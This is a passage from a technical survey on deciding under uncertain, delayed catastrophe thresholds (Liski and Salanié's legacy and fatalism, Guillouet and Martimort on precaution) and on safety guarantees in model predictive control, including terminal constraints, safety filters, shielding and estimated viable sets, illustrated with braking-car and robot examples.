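where h is the hazard rate, the chance per unit that the threshold comes next given that it is not below the current level. At level 20, h is 1/80, or 0.0125. For a planner climbing one unit a year with a = 0.1, any legacy above 0.125 falls even while the climb continues.

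### Delay also shrinks the loss

Delay affects the decision in a second way, because people usually give less weight to a loss the later it comes. If the planner discounts the future at a rate r per year, a loss that arrives after s years counts for e^(−rs) of its size. Averaging this over an exponential delay gives a weight of

w = a/(a + r).

With r = 0.03, the weight is 0.77 for a = 0.1 and 0.25 for a = 0.01. Because the delay is exponential, the weight is the same no matter how long ago the triggering happened.

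If we multiply the expected loss in the invented example by this weight, a planner who is sure that nothing has been triggered so far should stop at 40 when there is no delay, at about 45 when the average delay is 10 years, and at 62.5 when it is 100 years. This effect always favours going further, but it depends entirely on r. With an average delay of 100 years, lowering r from 0.03 to 0.001 raises the weight from 0.25 to 0.91, so anyone who rejects discounting harm to later generations will reject most of this reason for going further.

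### Three target levels

The legacy can push the decision either way. If a catastrophe is probably on its way, the planner may want to reduce the damage in advance, or may want to enjoy the benefits of a high level while they last. Liski and Salanié compare three levels to find out which. D(Q) is the damage if the catastrophe occurs while the level is Q, and D′(Q) is the extra damage from one more unit. The marginal gain is the value of raising the level by one unit and keeping it there, as long as no catastrophe occurs.

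- The no-catastrophe target is the best long-run level if there is no danger. The marginal gain is zero there.
- The already-triggered target is the best level for a planner who knows that the catastrophe is coming. There, the marginal gain equals w × D′(Q), because a higher level can only make the damage worse.
- The not-yet-triggered target is the level at which a planner who knows that the system is still safe should stop exploring. There, the marginal gain equals w × h(Q) × D(Q), because the next unit risks triggering the whole damage.

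Earlier economists had mostly made one of two assumptions. Some assumed that the probability of catastrophe depends only on the current state, which in effect treats the catastrophe as already pending. Others assumed that a catastrophe immediately follows its trigger, so anyone who has survived must be safe. The two groups sometimes gave conflicting policy advice, which Liski and Salanié attribute to these opposite assumptions about the past.

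Two versions of the invented example, both with an average delay of 10 years and r = 0.03, show how the order of the targets can reverse. In the first, the damage is 200 + Q, so most of the loss is fixed and retreating does little to reduce it. In the second, the damage is 0.1 × Q², so halving the level Q cuts the loss by three quarters.

| Target | Damage 200 + Q | Damage 0.1 × Q² |
|---|---|---|
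| No catastrophe | 80 | 80 |
| Already triggered | 72 | 32 |
| Not yet triggered | 45 | 47 |

The not-yet-triggered targets are nearly the same in the two versions, so a planner whose record shows no trigger would act almost identically in both, but the already-triggered targets are 40 units apart.

Liski and Salanié prove a condition that amounts to a test of which case applies. It compares the percentage by which one unit of retreat cuts the damage with the percentage chance that one unit of advance triggers the catastrophe. If the first is larger at the already-triggered target, that target lies below the not-yet-triggered one, and retreat is worthwhile when the legacy is high. The percentages at that target are about 6% and 1.5% for the damage of 0.1 × Q², which meets the condition, and about 0.4% and 3.6% for 200 + Q, which does not.

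### When less caution is better

Suppose that retreat does little to limit the damage, so that the already-triggered target is the higher of the two. Liski and Salanié prove that a planner who starts at a low level should then keep climbing or hold steady, and never retreat. The final level lies between the two targets. Unless the planner only approaches it without ever quite reaching it, the climb stops when

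marginal gain = w × [(1 − p) × h(Q) × D(Q) + p × D′(Q)].

The right-hand side is a weighted average. With probability 1 − p, the system is still safe, and another unit might trigger all of the damage. With probability p, the catastrophe is already coming, and another unit only adds to the damage. The condition gives the not-yet-triggered target when p is 0 and the already-triggered target when p is 1.

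A higher legacy at the stopping point therefore goes with a higher final level. With damage of 200 + Q, the condition gives these stopping levels:

| Legacy when the climb stops | Level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 72 |

Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. The planner has less reason to protect a future that may already be lost. The speed of the climb now affects where it should end. A planner limited to one unit a year should stop at 48, with a legacy of 0.16. A planner who makes the whole climb in one jump should go to 56, with a legacy of 0.56. The jump is the same as the one-shot margin problem, because the planner learns nothing on the way. The slow climber stops at a lower level because the uneventful years have made it more likely that there is still something to protect.

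In this example, a 20% chance that it is already too late raises the stopping level by less than four units, because there is still an 80% chance that it is not. The effect can be much larger when gains and losses are proportional to the level. Liski and Salanié apply the model to a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before triggering a climate catastrophe. Each unit emitted brings a fixed benefit and adds a fixed amount to the eventual damage. If the benefit exceeds w times the added damage, there is a critical legacy above which the planner should never stop, which makes the catastrophe certain. With a smaller legacy, the planner should emit as fast as possible and then stop at a finite budget.

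Whether a planner is in this position depends partly on the delay. With r = 0.03 and an average delay of 10 years, the benefit of a unit of emissions must exceed 77% of the damage it adds. With an average delay of 100 years, it need only exceed 25%. The model's condition for fatalism is therefore easiest to meet for slow catastrophes, for which the choice of discount rate is also most disputed.

Fatalism is also easy to abuse. People who profit from a higher level have a reason to claim that the limit has already been crossed, and nobody can check the claim until the catastrophe occurs. The argument for going on needs both a high legacy and evidence that retreat would do little to reduce the damage.

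### When to retreat and come back

If retreat limits the damage, a higher legacy makes more caution optimal, at least for a time. For example, a driver who may already be too close to avoid a collision should still brake, because a slower collision does less harm.

In the version of the example with damage of 0.1 × Q², suppose a planner inherits level 60 and can change it as quickly as necessary. Someone reached that level today in a single jump from 0, so the legacy is 0.60. While the level stays below the old record of 60, no new triggering is possible, and the best level at each moment balances the benefit lost by staying low against the chance that the catastrophe arrives while the level is high.

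| Years since the jump | Legacy | Best level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 38 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 47 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 58 |
| 32 and later | 0.06 and falling | 60 |

The immediate retreat cuts the possible damage by two thirds, from 360 to 118. If the catastrophe doesn't come, the planner becomes more confident and returns to 60 after about 32 years, but goes no higher. A planner facing damage of 200 + Q, with the same level and legacy, should stay at 60 throughout.

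Liski and Salanié prove that this pattern holds for all optimal paths that settle below both the no-catastrophe target and the top of the threshold's possible range. If the old record is above the not-yet-triggered target, the level eventually returns to that record and stays there. If the old record is lower, the planner ends at the not-yet-triggered target, and may stop exploring for a while before resuming. The legacy affects the depth and length of any retreat, but not the final level. The planner retreats or pauses to wait for evidence, and this caution ends once enough time has passed.

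Their model of a pandemic can produce either kind of policy. The level is the number of infected people, and the catastrophe is a collapse of the health system or the economy. A collapse causes a fixed loss of production, plus extra deaths in proportion to the number infected at the time. If the planner gives great weight to production, the loss is mostly fixed and the policy is fatalistic. In one simulation, infections start at 32, and the planner lets them rise to between 50 and 110, depending on the legacy. If the planner gives more weight to deaths, the policy starts with a lockdown. In another simulation, infections start at 230, fall during a complete lockdown, and then return to 230 as the planner relaxes it. A higher initial legacy makes the lockdown longer.

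Liski and Salanié also use the legacy to interpret the Nordic countries' different responses to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Liski and Salanié interpret this as belief in a high legacy, and the stricter early policies of Finland and Norway as belief in a low one. They made this interpretation after the event, and it does not test the model. It also works only if Sweden's planners thought that retreat would achieve little, since a high legacy otherwise justifies a lockdown in the model.

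### Precaution when retreat is impossible

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a similar problem in which each action brings an immediate benefit and adds to a stock that can never fall. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time jumps from zero to a fixed rate, and the planner does not notice the jump. The catastrophe ends all further benefits. Its damage doesn't depend directly on the stock, so the planner cannot reduce the damage by acting less.

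In this model, a planner who may not yet have passed the tipping point has a reason to go slowly, because passing it is irreversible. Continued survival strengthens this reason, because it makes it more likely that the tipping point still lies ahead. Near the top of the tipping point's possible range, however, the planner has almost certainly passed it already, so the best policy is to act with little restraint.

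In one of Guillouet and Martimort's examples, the tipping point is at a stock of 0 with probability 0.9, in which case the planner has passed it from the start, and otherwise at 10. A planner who ignored the future would choose an action of 2. One who knew that the tipping point was at 10 would start at about 0.6, but the uncertain planner starts at about 1.85. By time 4.9, survival has cut the probability that the tipping point has already been passed from 90% to about 6%. From then until the stock reaches 10, the uncertain planner acts more cautiously than the informed one would at the same date. Guillouet and Martimort attribute this to the good news from survival. The uncertain planner's larger earlier actions also matter, because they have left less room before the stock reaches 10. The uncertain planner reaches 10 at time 18.3, compared with 24.7 for the informed planner and 5 for one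 who ignores the future.

This agrees with Liski and Salanié's finding that a high legacy can justify less caution when preparation cannot limit the damage. But in the cases Guillouet and Martimort solve, the planner is less cautious than an informed planner would be, yet still holds back more than someone who ignored the future, as long as the tipping point may lie ahead.

Guillouet and Martimort defend the precautionary principle as a rule for people who may decide badly. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (2026), a society delegates decisions to officials who see the current stock but hold biased beliefs. Capping early actions can then improve welfare by limiting the officials' discretion. In an earlier working paper, they find that an initial restriction is optimal when people are unlikely to pass the tipping point early on, because decision-makers would otherwise increase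 their actions too quickly.

The size of the benefit is less clear. In another version of *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort find that decision-makers who cannot observe past actions are cautious of their own accord, and that the resulting mistakes do little harm. The case for a cap therefore depends on what is wrong with the decision-makers, not only on uncertainty about the tipping point.

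### Assumptions behind the results

Liski and Salanié assume that a pending catastrophe arrives at the same rate at every level, so retreat can reduce the damage but not delay the catastrophe. In many earlier models, a lower level also makes the catastrophe less likely to arrive soon. Where that is true, the case for fatalism is weaker. Their planner also gets no warning before the catastrophe. A reliable sign that the planner has or has not crossed the threshold would move the legacy towards 1 or 0 much faster than waiting does.

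The prior distribution of the threshold matters at least as much. Long survival gradually corrects a wrong belief about levels already reached, but gives little information about higher levels, where the planner must decide whether to go on. In the example with damage of 200 + Q, if the threshold's range is 0 to 70 instead of 0 to 100, the not-yet-triggered target falls from 45 to 32. A planner who believed in the wider range would go well past 32 without seeing any sign of the mistake.

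Because the delay is exponential, a single number that fades smoothly can summarize the whole history of danger. With other delays, we would draw different conclusions from the same quiet years. For example, if the catastrophe always arrived exactly 10 years after its trigger, the legacy of the jump to 20 would stay at 0.20 for 10 years and then drop to zero.

The planner must also know the rate a, which is often the hardest part of a slow failure to determine. Suppose that a is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01. Twenty years after the jump to 20, the legacy is then 0.11, compared with 0.03 if the planner is sure of the faster rate. After 50 years it is still 0.07, compared with 0.002. Years without a catastrophe rule out the fast catastrophes first, so most of the remaining danger comes from the slow ones. A planner who is unsure of the delay should therefore take much longer to treat survival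 as proof of safety and, if retreat limits the damage, has reason to stay back longer.

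## Guarantees for controllers with a short lookahead

Someone who raises a pollution level in steps can only estimate the chance of having already crossed the threshold. A car or robot controller usually has more information, because its designer can model how the machine moves. With this model, the controller can reject any action that does not leave it a way to stay safe. Control engineers have proved that several checks of this kind prevent failure, and some of them work with a very short lookahead. Each has a drawback, usually lower speed or more computing time.

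### How model predictive control works

Most of these proofs concern model predictive control, in which a controller keeps replanning over a short stretch of the future. The robotics textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes it as a cycle of four steps:

1. Estimate the current state and update the target and the known obstacles.
2. Predict the next N steps, and search for the cheapest sequence of actions that keeps every predicted state within the limits.
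3. Apply only the first action of that sequence.
4. Measure again, move the window forward by one step, and repeat.

The controller might minimise fuel, time or distance from a target. With steps of 0.1 s and a lookahead of 2 s, it plans 20 actions, applies the first, and plans another 20. Replanning lets it correct for gusts, worn parts and changes in the task, but does not guarantee recursive feasibility, the property that a controller which finds an allowed plan now will also find one at every later step. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) lists the lack of this guarantee among the method's main drawbacks.

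The braking car from the earlier example shows how the method can fail. The car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s², so its point of no return is 75 m from the obstacle. A controller that looks 2 s ahead and accepts any collision-free plan lets the car drive on until it is 48 m away. Replanning every 0.1 s does not help, because each plan can put off braking until its last moments, and the controller applies only the plan's first action.

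Between 75 m and 48 m, the controller therefore finds nine plans in a row that obey every limit, although the crash is already unavoidable. It first fails to find a plan at about 45 m, one second after its last chance to avoid the crash.

*Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Jordana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure in a simulated robot arm that had to move a cup of coffee past an obstacle without spilling it. The controller checked every plan for collisions with the obstacle, but its plans covered only 0.15 s. The arm headed straight for its goal until it could no longer avoid a collision.

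### A lookahead that reaches H*

The most direct remedy is to look far enough ahead, and H* plus one step is enough. Every course of action from an irrecoverable state fails within H*, so any state with a plan that stays within the limits for that long is viable. Suppose the controller has an allowed plan lasting H* plus one step and applies its first action. The rest of the plan is still allowed and lasts H*, so the new state is viable. From a viable state, some course of action avoids failure forever, and the beginning of that course is an allowed plan for the next step. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

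The car at 30 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, needs a lookahead of 5.1 s. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers generally cannot tell how long a lookahead must be, and that even if they could, computing such long plans might be too slow.

Sometimes geometry supplies a bound. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, consider a vehicle that cannot stop and has to steer around a circular obstacle. Once it is two turning radii and a small clearance away from the obstacle, it can drive in circles forever, so those positions are safe. It can reach them by driving in a straight line, or by turning through a half circle and then driving away. If R is the radius of the obstacle, r the turning radius, δ the clearance and v the top speed, the lookahead need not exceed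 the smaller of

2(R + r + δ)/v and ((2 + π)r + δ)/v.

With a turning radius of 6 m, a clearance of 1 m and a top speed of 10 m/s, the bound for an obstacle of radius 20 m is 3.2 s. A bigger obstacle does not raise the bound, because the second formula does not contain R. Wiltz and colleagues also require each plan to pass through the region known to be safe. They prove, under mild technical conditions, that the states with such a plan form a control-invariant set. The designer therefore needs to know some safe region and how long the vehicle can take to get there, but not H*.

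A controller with a long lookahead also has to meet a deadline. According to the textbook, it must estimate the state, compute the plan and send the command within a single step, with time to spare. It must do so in every step, not just on average, because after an overrun it acts on an outdated state, and at 30 m/s the car moves 3 m in each step. Extending the lookahead from 2 s to 5.1 s raises the number of planned steps from 20 to 51. Longer steps would reduce this number but make the controller slower to react. The controller could also hold the later actions of each plan constant, which simplifies the search but excludes some plans, possibly including the only allowed ones.

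### Ending every plan in a safe set

A terminal constraint makes a long lookahead unnecessary by restricting where plans may end. The designer chooses a control-invariant set S within the limits and requires every plan to end in S. Let the planned actions be u(0), u(1), …, u(N − 1) and the predicted states x(0), x(1), …, x(N). Recursive feasibility follows from a shifting argument:

1. The controller has a plan in which all the states from x(0) to x(N) are allowed and x(N) lies in S.
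2. It applies u(0). If the model is correct, the machine arrives exactly at x(1).
3. The remaining actions, u(1) to u(N − 1), lead from x(1) to x(N) through allowed states. They form a plan that is one action too short.
4. Since x(N) lies in S, which is control-invariant, some action keeps the machine in S for another step. Adding this action to the end gives a full plan of N actions that stays within the limits and ends in S.
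5. An allowed plan therefore exists at x(1), and the argument can start again from there.

The shifted plan only proves that an allowed plan exists. The controller doesn't have to follow it, and will often find a better one. The argument works for any N and doesn't depend on H*, so a controller that looks one step ahead has the same guarantee as one that looks a thousand. Every state on a plan is viable, because the machine could follow the rest of the plan from there and then stay in S forever.

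For the car, the simplest choice of S is the set of states in which it is stopped before the obstacle. Every plan must then end with the car stopped. The brakes slow the car by 6 m/s each second, so with a lookahead of 2 s, no such plan exists when the car is going faster than 12 m/s.

| Lookahead | Top speed, dry road | Stopping distance at that speed | Top speed, wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
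| 1 s | 6 m/s (22 km/h) | 3 m | 3 m/s |
| 2 s | 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 12 m | 6 m/s |
| 3 s | 18 m/s (65 km/h) | 27 m | 9 m/s |
| 4 s | 24 m/s (86 km/h) | 48 m | 12 m/s |
| 5 s | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75 m | 15 m/s |

The controller's short lookahead therefore limits the car's speed, even on an empty road. At 12 m/s, the car needs 83 s for a kilometre that it could cover in 33 s at 30 m/s. The speed it can hold is slightly lower. At exactly 12 m/s, the only plan that ends at rest is to brake at once. To keep its speed for another 0.1 s, the car must be able to stop in the remaining 1.9 s, which limits it to 11.4 m/s. Lunardi and colleagues describe the same problem in robots. Engineers usually know the states in which a robot can rest, but a robot that must be able to reach one by the end of every plan has to move slowly.

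A larger set S removes most of this drawback. The car's whole viable set, in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/12, is also control-invariant. If plans may end anywhere in it, a lookahead of 0.1 s lets the car travel at 30 m/s and still stop in time. Wang and colleagues computed such a set numerically for a simulated car, and their controller avoided collisions in nearly every run with lookaheads from 0.1 to 0.4 s. For most machines, though, engineers can only estimate the viable set, and an estimate may not be control-invariant.

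Even with an exactly known viable set, the controller still needs data about the road. To confirm that a car travelling at 30 m/s is in the set, a sensor or map has to show that the next 75 m are clear. With the 60 m view over a hill crest from the earlier example, the car must slow to √(12 × 60) ≈ 26.8 m/s, no matter how far ahead the controller plans.

Some designers replace the terminal constraint with a penalty on the final state, which is easier to satisfy but proves less. The textbook gives an example in which a deviation grows to *a* times its size at each step unless the controller acts, with *a* greater than 1. A controller that looks one step ahead and penalizes only the present deviation and its own effort never acts, because acting takes effort and reduces only the next deviation, which it does not penalize. The deviation therefore keeps growing. Adding a penalty on the next deviation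 brings it under control only if the penalty's weight s is greater than r(*a* − 1), where r is the weight on effort. This threshold is specific to the example, and the textbook warns that a large penalty chosen arbitrarily does not replace checking the end state.

### Keeping a backup ready

A terminal constraint works when the designer can build it into the controller. But the controller may be a learning program or a human driver, and then a separate safety filter has to check each action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a predictive safety filter for this purpose. At every step, it does the following:

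1. It receives the action that the controller proposes.
2. It searches for a plan of N steps that stays within the limits, ends in a set known to be safe, and begins with an action as close as possible to the proposed one.
3. It applies the first action of that plan. If the proposed action is safe, the two are identical and the filter changes nothing.
4. If it finds no plan, it searches again over only the steps left in its last successful plan. The rest of that plan always solves this shorter problem.
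5. Once those steps have run out, the machine is in the safe set, and a simple controller keeps it there.

The guarantee holds because the filter always has a checked route from the current state to a set of safe end states. It must have one at the start. After each step, it either has a new route or is one step further along the old one. This stays true even when proposals are bad or searches fail, so the set of safe end states can be small and simple.

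The lookahead then determines how far from that small set the machine may go. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* with a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The pendulum may lean up to about 17° from the vertical, but the motor can hold it only up to 8.6°. At rest at 12°, it is within its limits but already in an irrecoverable state. The filter's end set is a small region around the upright position. With plans of 2 steps, or 0.1 s, the filter admits few states outside that region. It admits more with 5 steps and nearly the whole viable set with 20. However, it needs several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than simpler filters do.

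Model predictive shielding replaces the search with a simulation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a variant of the predictive safety filter that tests a single fixed backup manoeuvre. The shield predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state. If the simulation reaches a safe set without breaking a limit, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it starts the backup manoeuvre at once. The safety argument is the same as for the filter, because the shield allows an action only if the backup manoeuvre will still work afterwards.

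For the car, the backup manoeuvre is full braking. Before allowing the car to hold 30 m/s for another 0.1 s, the shield simulates 3 m at that speed and then 75 m of braking. It allows this if at least 78 m remain and otherwise brakes, so the car stops less than 3 m short of the obstacle. This simulation covers 5.1 s. A shield that could simulate only 2 s would have to limit the car to about 12 m/s, just as the terminal constraint does.

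Simulating one manoeuvre takes less computation than searching all possible plans, but Lunardi and colleagues warn that a long simulation can still be too slow for real-time control. They also note that a controller designed without regard to safety may trigger the backup so often that performance suffers. A shield whose only backup is braking keeps the car out of states where it could have swerved to safety. Miller and colleagues' monitor blocked a harmless controller for the same reason.

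Filters also lose performance because they don't know what the controller will propose next. In the pendulum simulation, Wabersich and colleagues gave an idealised filter all the future commands. It intervened only during the first two seconds of a ten-second run and changed the commands far less in total than any of the practical filters.

A controller with a terminal constraint can store its last plan in the same way. Lunardi and colleagues prove that S then need not be control-invariant, as long as, for some number k smaller than N, the machine can reach S in N steps from every state where it can reach S in k steps. When a machine following its last plan is k steps from the end, a full new plan therefore exists. However, the machine may have to follow an old plan for up to N steps without correcting it.

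If the controller finds no new plan, the robot still needs a way to stop. In Lunardi and colleagues' procedure, a second processor computes a path from the end of the last plan to a standstill while the robot follows that plan. The robot stays safe if such a path exists from every state in S and the processor finishes before the plan runs out. A larger S allows faster movement but contains states that need longer stopping paths, which take longer to compute. The available computing time therefore limits how large S can be.

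### When the assumptions fail

These proofs all assume that the machine moves as the model predicts. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (Asadi and Sharma, 2026) explicitly excludes outside disturbances and errors in the full model, because its controller may follow a stored plan for many steps.

Suppose the car's brakes give 5.5 m/s² instead of 6. With a 5 s lookahead, the car starts to brake 75 m from the obstacle when it needs 82 m, and hits it at 8.7 m/s. With the shield, it starts to brake 75 to 78 m away and hits at 6.5 to 8.7 m/s. The terminal constraint with a 2 s lookahead caps the car's speed at 12 m/s. The car then starts to brake 12 m away and hits at 3.5 m/s if it keeps braking, so the cap reduces the damage even though the guarantee fails.

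In the last case, the shifting argument fails at its second step because the car does not reach x(1). After 0.1 s of braking, it is going slightly too fast. According to the model, it now needs 10 cm more than the remaining distance, so the search finds no plan. A controller with a stored plan would keep braking, but one without has no instruction for this situation.

Correcting the model can also invalidate the argument. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves recursive feasibility on the assumption that the forecast of disease transmission is exact, but in practice its controller updates the forecast at every step. A shifted plan that was allowed under the old forecast may violate a limit under the new one. The controller is then no longer guaranteed to find the next plan, although the update does not make the action already taken unsafe.

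Designers usually protect against errors by assuming that they stay below some bound and planning with margins that cover them. *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) proves that this restores recursive feasibility. Each predicted state must clear the limits by the furthest that disturbances could have pushed the machine by then, and the final state must lie deep enough inside the end set. After a disturbed step, the shifted plan starts from a slightly wrong position, but each of its states is now one step nearer and needs a smaller margin. The reduction in margin makes up for the error.

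These margins grow with the lookahead. Asadi and Sharma use a simplified model for most of each plan and bound its error by a rule of the form

next error = ρ × current error + δ,

where δ is the new error from each step and ρ is how much one step can magnify an existing error. In their numerical example, ρ is 1.215. If δ is the same at every step, the bound reaches about 10δ after 6 steps and 224δ after 20. A lookahead can therefore be too long as well as too short, because the margins may eventually leave no allowed states.

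The margin and the short lookahead both reduce the car's top speed. With a 2 s lookahead, the cautious designer, who assumes only 4.5 m/s² of braking, must cap the speed at 9 m/s instead of 12 m/s. When the designer has no firm bound, the filter from 2018 can use a region that contains the true state with a chosen probability, but it then guarantees safety only with that probability.

A controller that must guard against every possible fault may be unable to find a plan. Laouar, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility-Guided Safety-Aware Model Predictive Control for Jump Markov Linear Systems*, discuss a six-rotor drone inspecting a narrow mineshaft. Any rotor may fail, and the controller may take a while to notice. A cautious controller would look for a single sequence of commands that is safe whichever rotor has failed, but near a wall there may be no such sequence for the whole lookahead.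 If the controller requires this safety for fewer steps, it can find a plan again, but the drone may be unsafe if the fault goes undetected for longer than that. At each step, Laouar and colleagues' controller therefore requires it for as many steps as it can while still finding a plan.

When an error exceeds the bound, the controller needs a way to recover. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They add a second optimisation that allows but penalises violations of the limits. It always has a solution, and they prove that it steers the system back towards states from which the original filter works. No such method can rescue a car that is already past its point of no return, because relaxing the limits in the plan does not prevent the collision.

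Recursive feasibility guarantees that an allowed plan exists, but the search may miss it or take too long. Asadi and Sharma note that the usual search methods cannot prove that no plan exists, so a failed search may mean only that the method got stuck. Their controller independently checks every plan before using it, and falls back on the stored plan if no new one passes. If the model is correct, a failed or late search reduces performance but not safety.

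The proofs also do not cover obstacles that appear without warning. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, a car travelling at 12 m/s will hit them at 6.9 m/s, and one travelling at 30 m/s will hit them at 28.4 m/s. To rule this out, a designer would have to treat every place where someone might step out as an obstacle, and slow the car to 9.8 m/s wherever such a place was 8 m ahead. Requiring the car to end at rest does not guarantee safety either, since a car that stops on a level crossing meets the requirement but is not safe if a train is coming.

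## When the safe set is itself an estimate

The guarantees for controllers with a short lookahead depend on a set of safe states, which engineers usually have to estimate from samples, simulations or measurements. The estimated set can wrongly exclude a viable state (a false alarm) or include an irrecoverable one (a false clearance). False clearances are more serious because they can lead to the loss of the machine, while false alarms only reduce performance.

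### A boundary drawn from samples

In 2004 Kalisiak and van de Panne built a program that lets a person steer a simulated vehicle and overrides the steering only when necessary. They prepare the boundary in advance:

1. They pick a large number of states at random.
2. A slow but trusted test labels each state as viable or not. It can be a formula, a set of trial results or a rule of thumb.
3. They rescale positions, speeds and angles so that the boundary's bends are of similar size in every direction.
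4. They discard samples far from the boundary, which have no effect on its shape.

During driving, the program gives each new state the label of the nearest stored sample. Suppose the nearest samples for the car at 30 m/s are an irrecoverable state at 60 m from the obstacle and a viable one at 76 m. The program puts the boundary halfway, at 68 m, although the car needs 75 m to stop. Both samples are labeled correctly, but a car that starts braking at 68 m hits the obstacle at 9.2 m/s. With samples at 74 m and 90 m, the boundary would be at 82 m, and the 7 m error would only cause false alarms.

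Thirty times a second, the program predicts where the vehicle will go if the driver holds the controls still. It looks ahead 10 or 15 steps, which is at most half a second. If the predicted path stays inside the estimated boundary, the driver's input goes through. If not, the program tests a few other constant inputs and applies the acceptable one closest to the driver's. When no constant input is acceptable but the vehicle is still inside the boundary, it applies the one that delays the crossing longest.

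With an exact boundary, one step of lookahead would be enough for safety, so Kalisiak and van de Panne look further ahead only to make the corrections gentler.

Kalisiak and van de Panne's estimated boundary lies too far in at some places and too far out at others. They accept the false alarms because these only make the program more conservative. They worry much more about false clearances, because the vehicle can pass the point of no return unnoticed. If the vehicle does end up outside the boundary, the program picks the input whose predicted path spends the least time there. It also ignores crossings that last no longer than a short grace period, usually one step, because many of these are noise in the estimate. Kalisiak and van de Panne also suggest shrinking the estimated set by a small percentage, so that a shallow crossing of the new boundary would probably not cross the true one,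 but they had not yet tried this.

The other two measures make sense only with that reserve. No path leads from an irrecoverable state back into the viable set, so a vehicle that has really crossed the boundary cannot return, even if it tries to keep its time outside short. A grace period also allows both real and spurious crossings.

In the run that Kalisiak and van de Panne show, the program kept a car on a winding track, but they give no failure rates, so readers can't tell how often a false clearance led to a crash. The method also needs many more samples as state variables are added. A rocket with two state variables needed 1,218 stored samples, while a car with three needed 42,117 on the track and 176,545 among four obstacles. In tests with more variables, the number became unmanageable. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) avoids storing samples by training a neural network on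 states at the edge of the viable set. A drone's controller then queries the network in every planning cycle to find how fast the drone may move in a given direction.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a modern version of the shrunken boundary. A neural network learns to score states from labelled examples, and the controller keeps the score above the smallest margin that leaves no false clearances among labelled states not used in training. This replaces a guessed percentage with a measured margin, but states outside the sample could still be falsely cleared. Even if 10,000 irrecoverable test states produced no false clearances, a true rate of 3 in 10,000 would still be plausible. The rate could be higher because the margin is tuned on those same states.

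The labels can also be wrong. A state counts as safe if some manoeuvre from a fixed library keeps the vehicle clear of obstacles for T seconds. A small library causes only false alarms, since the vehicle may have escapes that the library lacks. But if T is shorter than the needed lookahead, H*, some irrecoverable states are labelled safe. The test states would not expose this error, because they are labelled the same way.

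### Bracketing the point of no return

Besides an inner approximation, an engineer can compute an outer one, which contains all the viable states and possibly some irrecoverable ones. The point of no return then lies between the edges of the two. If the car can brake at somewhere between 4.5 and 6 m/s², then at 30 m/s every distance above 100 m is viable and every distance below 75 m is irrecoverable. Distances in between could be either.

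Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, compute both sets for a car with a weak engine on a hilly road that ends in a cliff at each side:

1. They start with the tops and bottoms of the hills, where the car can stand still. Around several of these points they find a small region at whose edge some available acceleration always points inwards, so the car can stay there forever.
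2. They divide the other states into boxes. If one choice of acceleration takes every state in a box into the region already proved viable, without breaking a limit on the way, they add the box to the inner approximation.
3. If every possible acceleration takes the whole box over a cliff, past the speed limit or into states they have already ruled out, they mark the box as irrecoverable.
4. They cut the undecided boxes in half and try again.

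The method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so rounding errors cannot make it prove something false. Finding the starting regions took 10 seconds on a laptop processor, and the rest took 1 hour and 23 minutes. A band of undecided boxes remained at the end.

A controller has to treat the band between the inner and outer approximations as unsafe. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) calls outer approximations "not very useful" for designing controllers, because a machine may be unable to stay inside one. But an outer approximation puts an upper limit on the performance lost by using the inner one, since any wrongly excluded states must lie in the band. Without it, an engineer can't tell a tight estimate from a needlessly conservative one. In an example from *Controlled invariant sets* (2021), the computed inner set is a single point,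 although the true set is a region.

### Robots among moving obstacles

The usual algorithm for computing a viable set starts with a grid of all allowed states. It removes each state from which every action leads off the remaining grid, and repeats this until no such states remain. Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2019), in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, identify three shortcuts that can produce false clearances and correct each of them.

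| Shortcut | How it causes a false clearance | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| An approximate formula predicts each step | The robot ends up somewhere other than predicted | Use an exact formula |
| The algorithm checks only the ends of each step | The path between them cuts through an obstacle | Check the whole path |
| An action passes if it ends near a remaining grid point | The robot actually ends up outside the limits | Lay out the grid so that every action ends exactly on a grid point |

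With these corrections, the algorithm finds only viable states, provided the robot moves as modelled. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* pursues the same goal by overestimating the set of irrecoverable states at every grid spacing.

Moving obstacles make this harder because whether a position is safe then depends on the time. Bouguerra and colleagues add time to the grid as another dimension, but the grid has to end somewhere, and every plan eventually runs past that end, so the algorithm would reject every state. Their earlier paper, *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2015), therefore guarantees safety in the general case only up to a chosen time.

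The guarantee can last forever in two special cases. If the obstacles eventually stop or leave, the last moment on the grid can represent all later ones. If they repeat their movements, like a revolving door, the end of one cycle connects to the start of the next.

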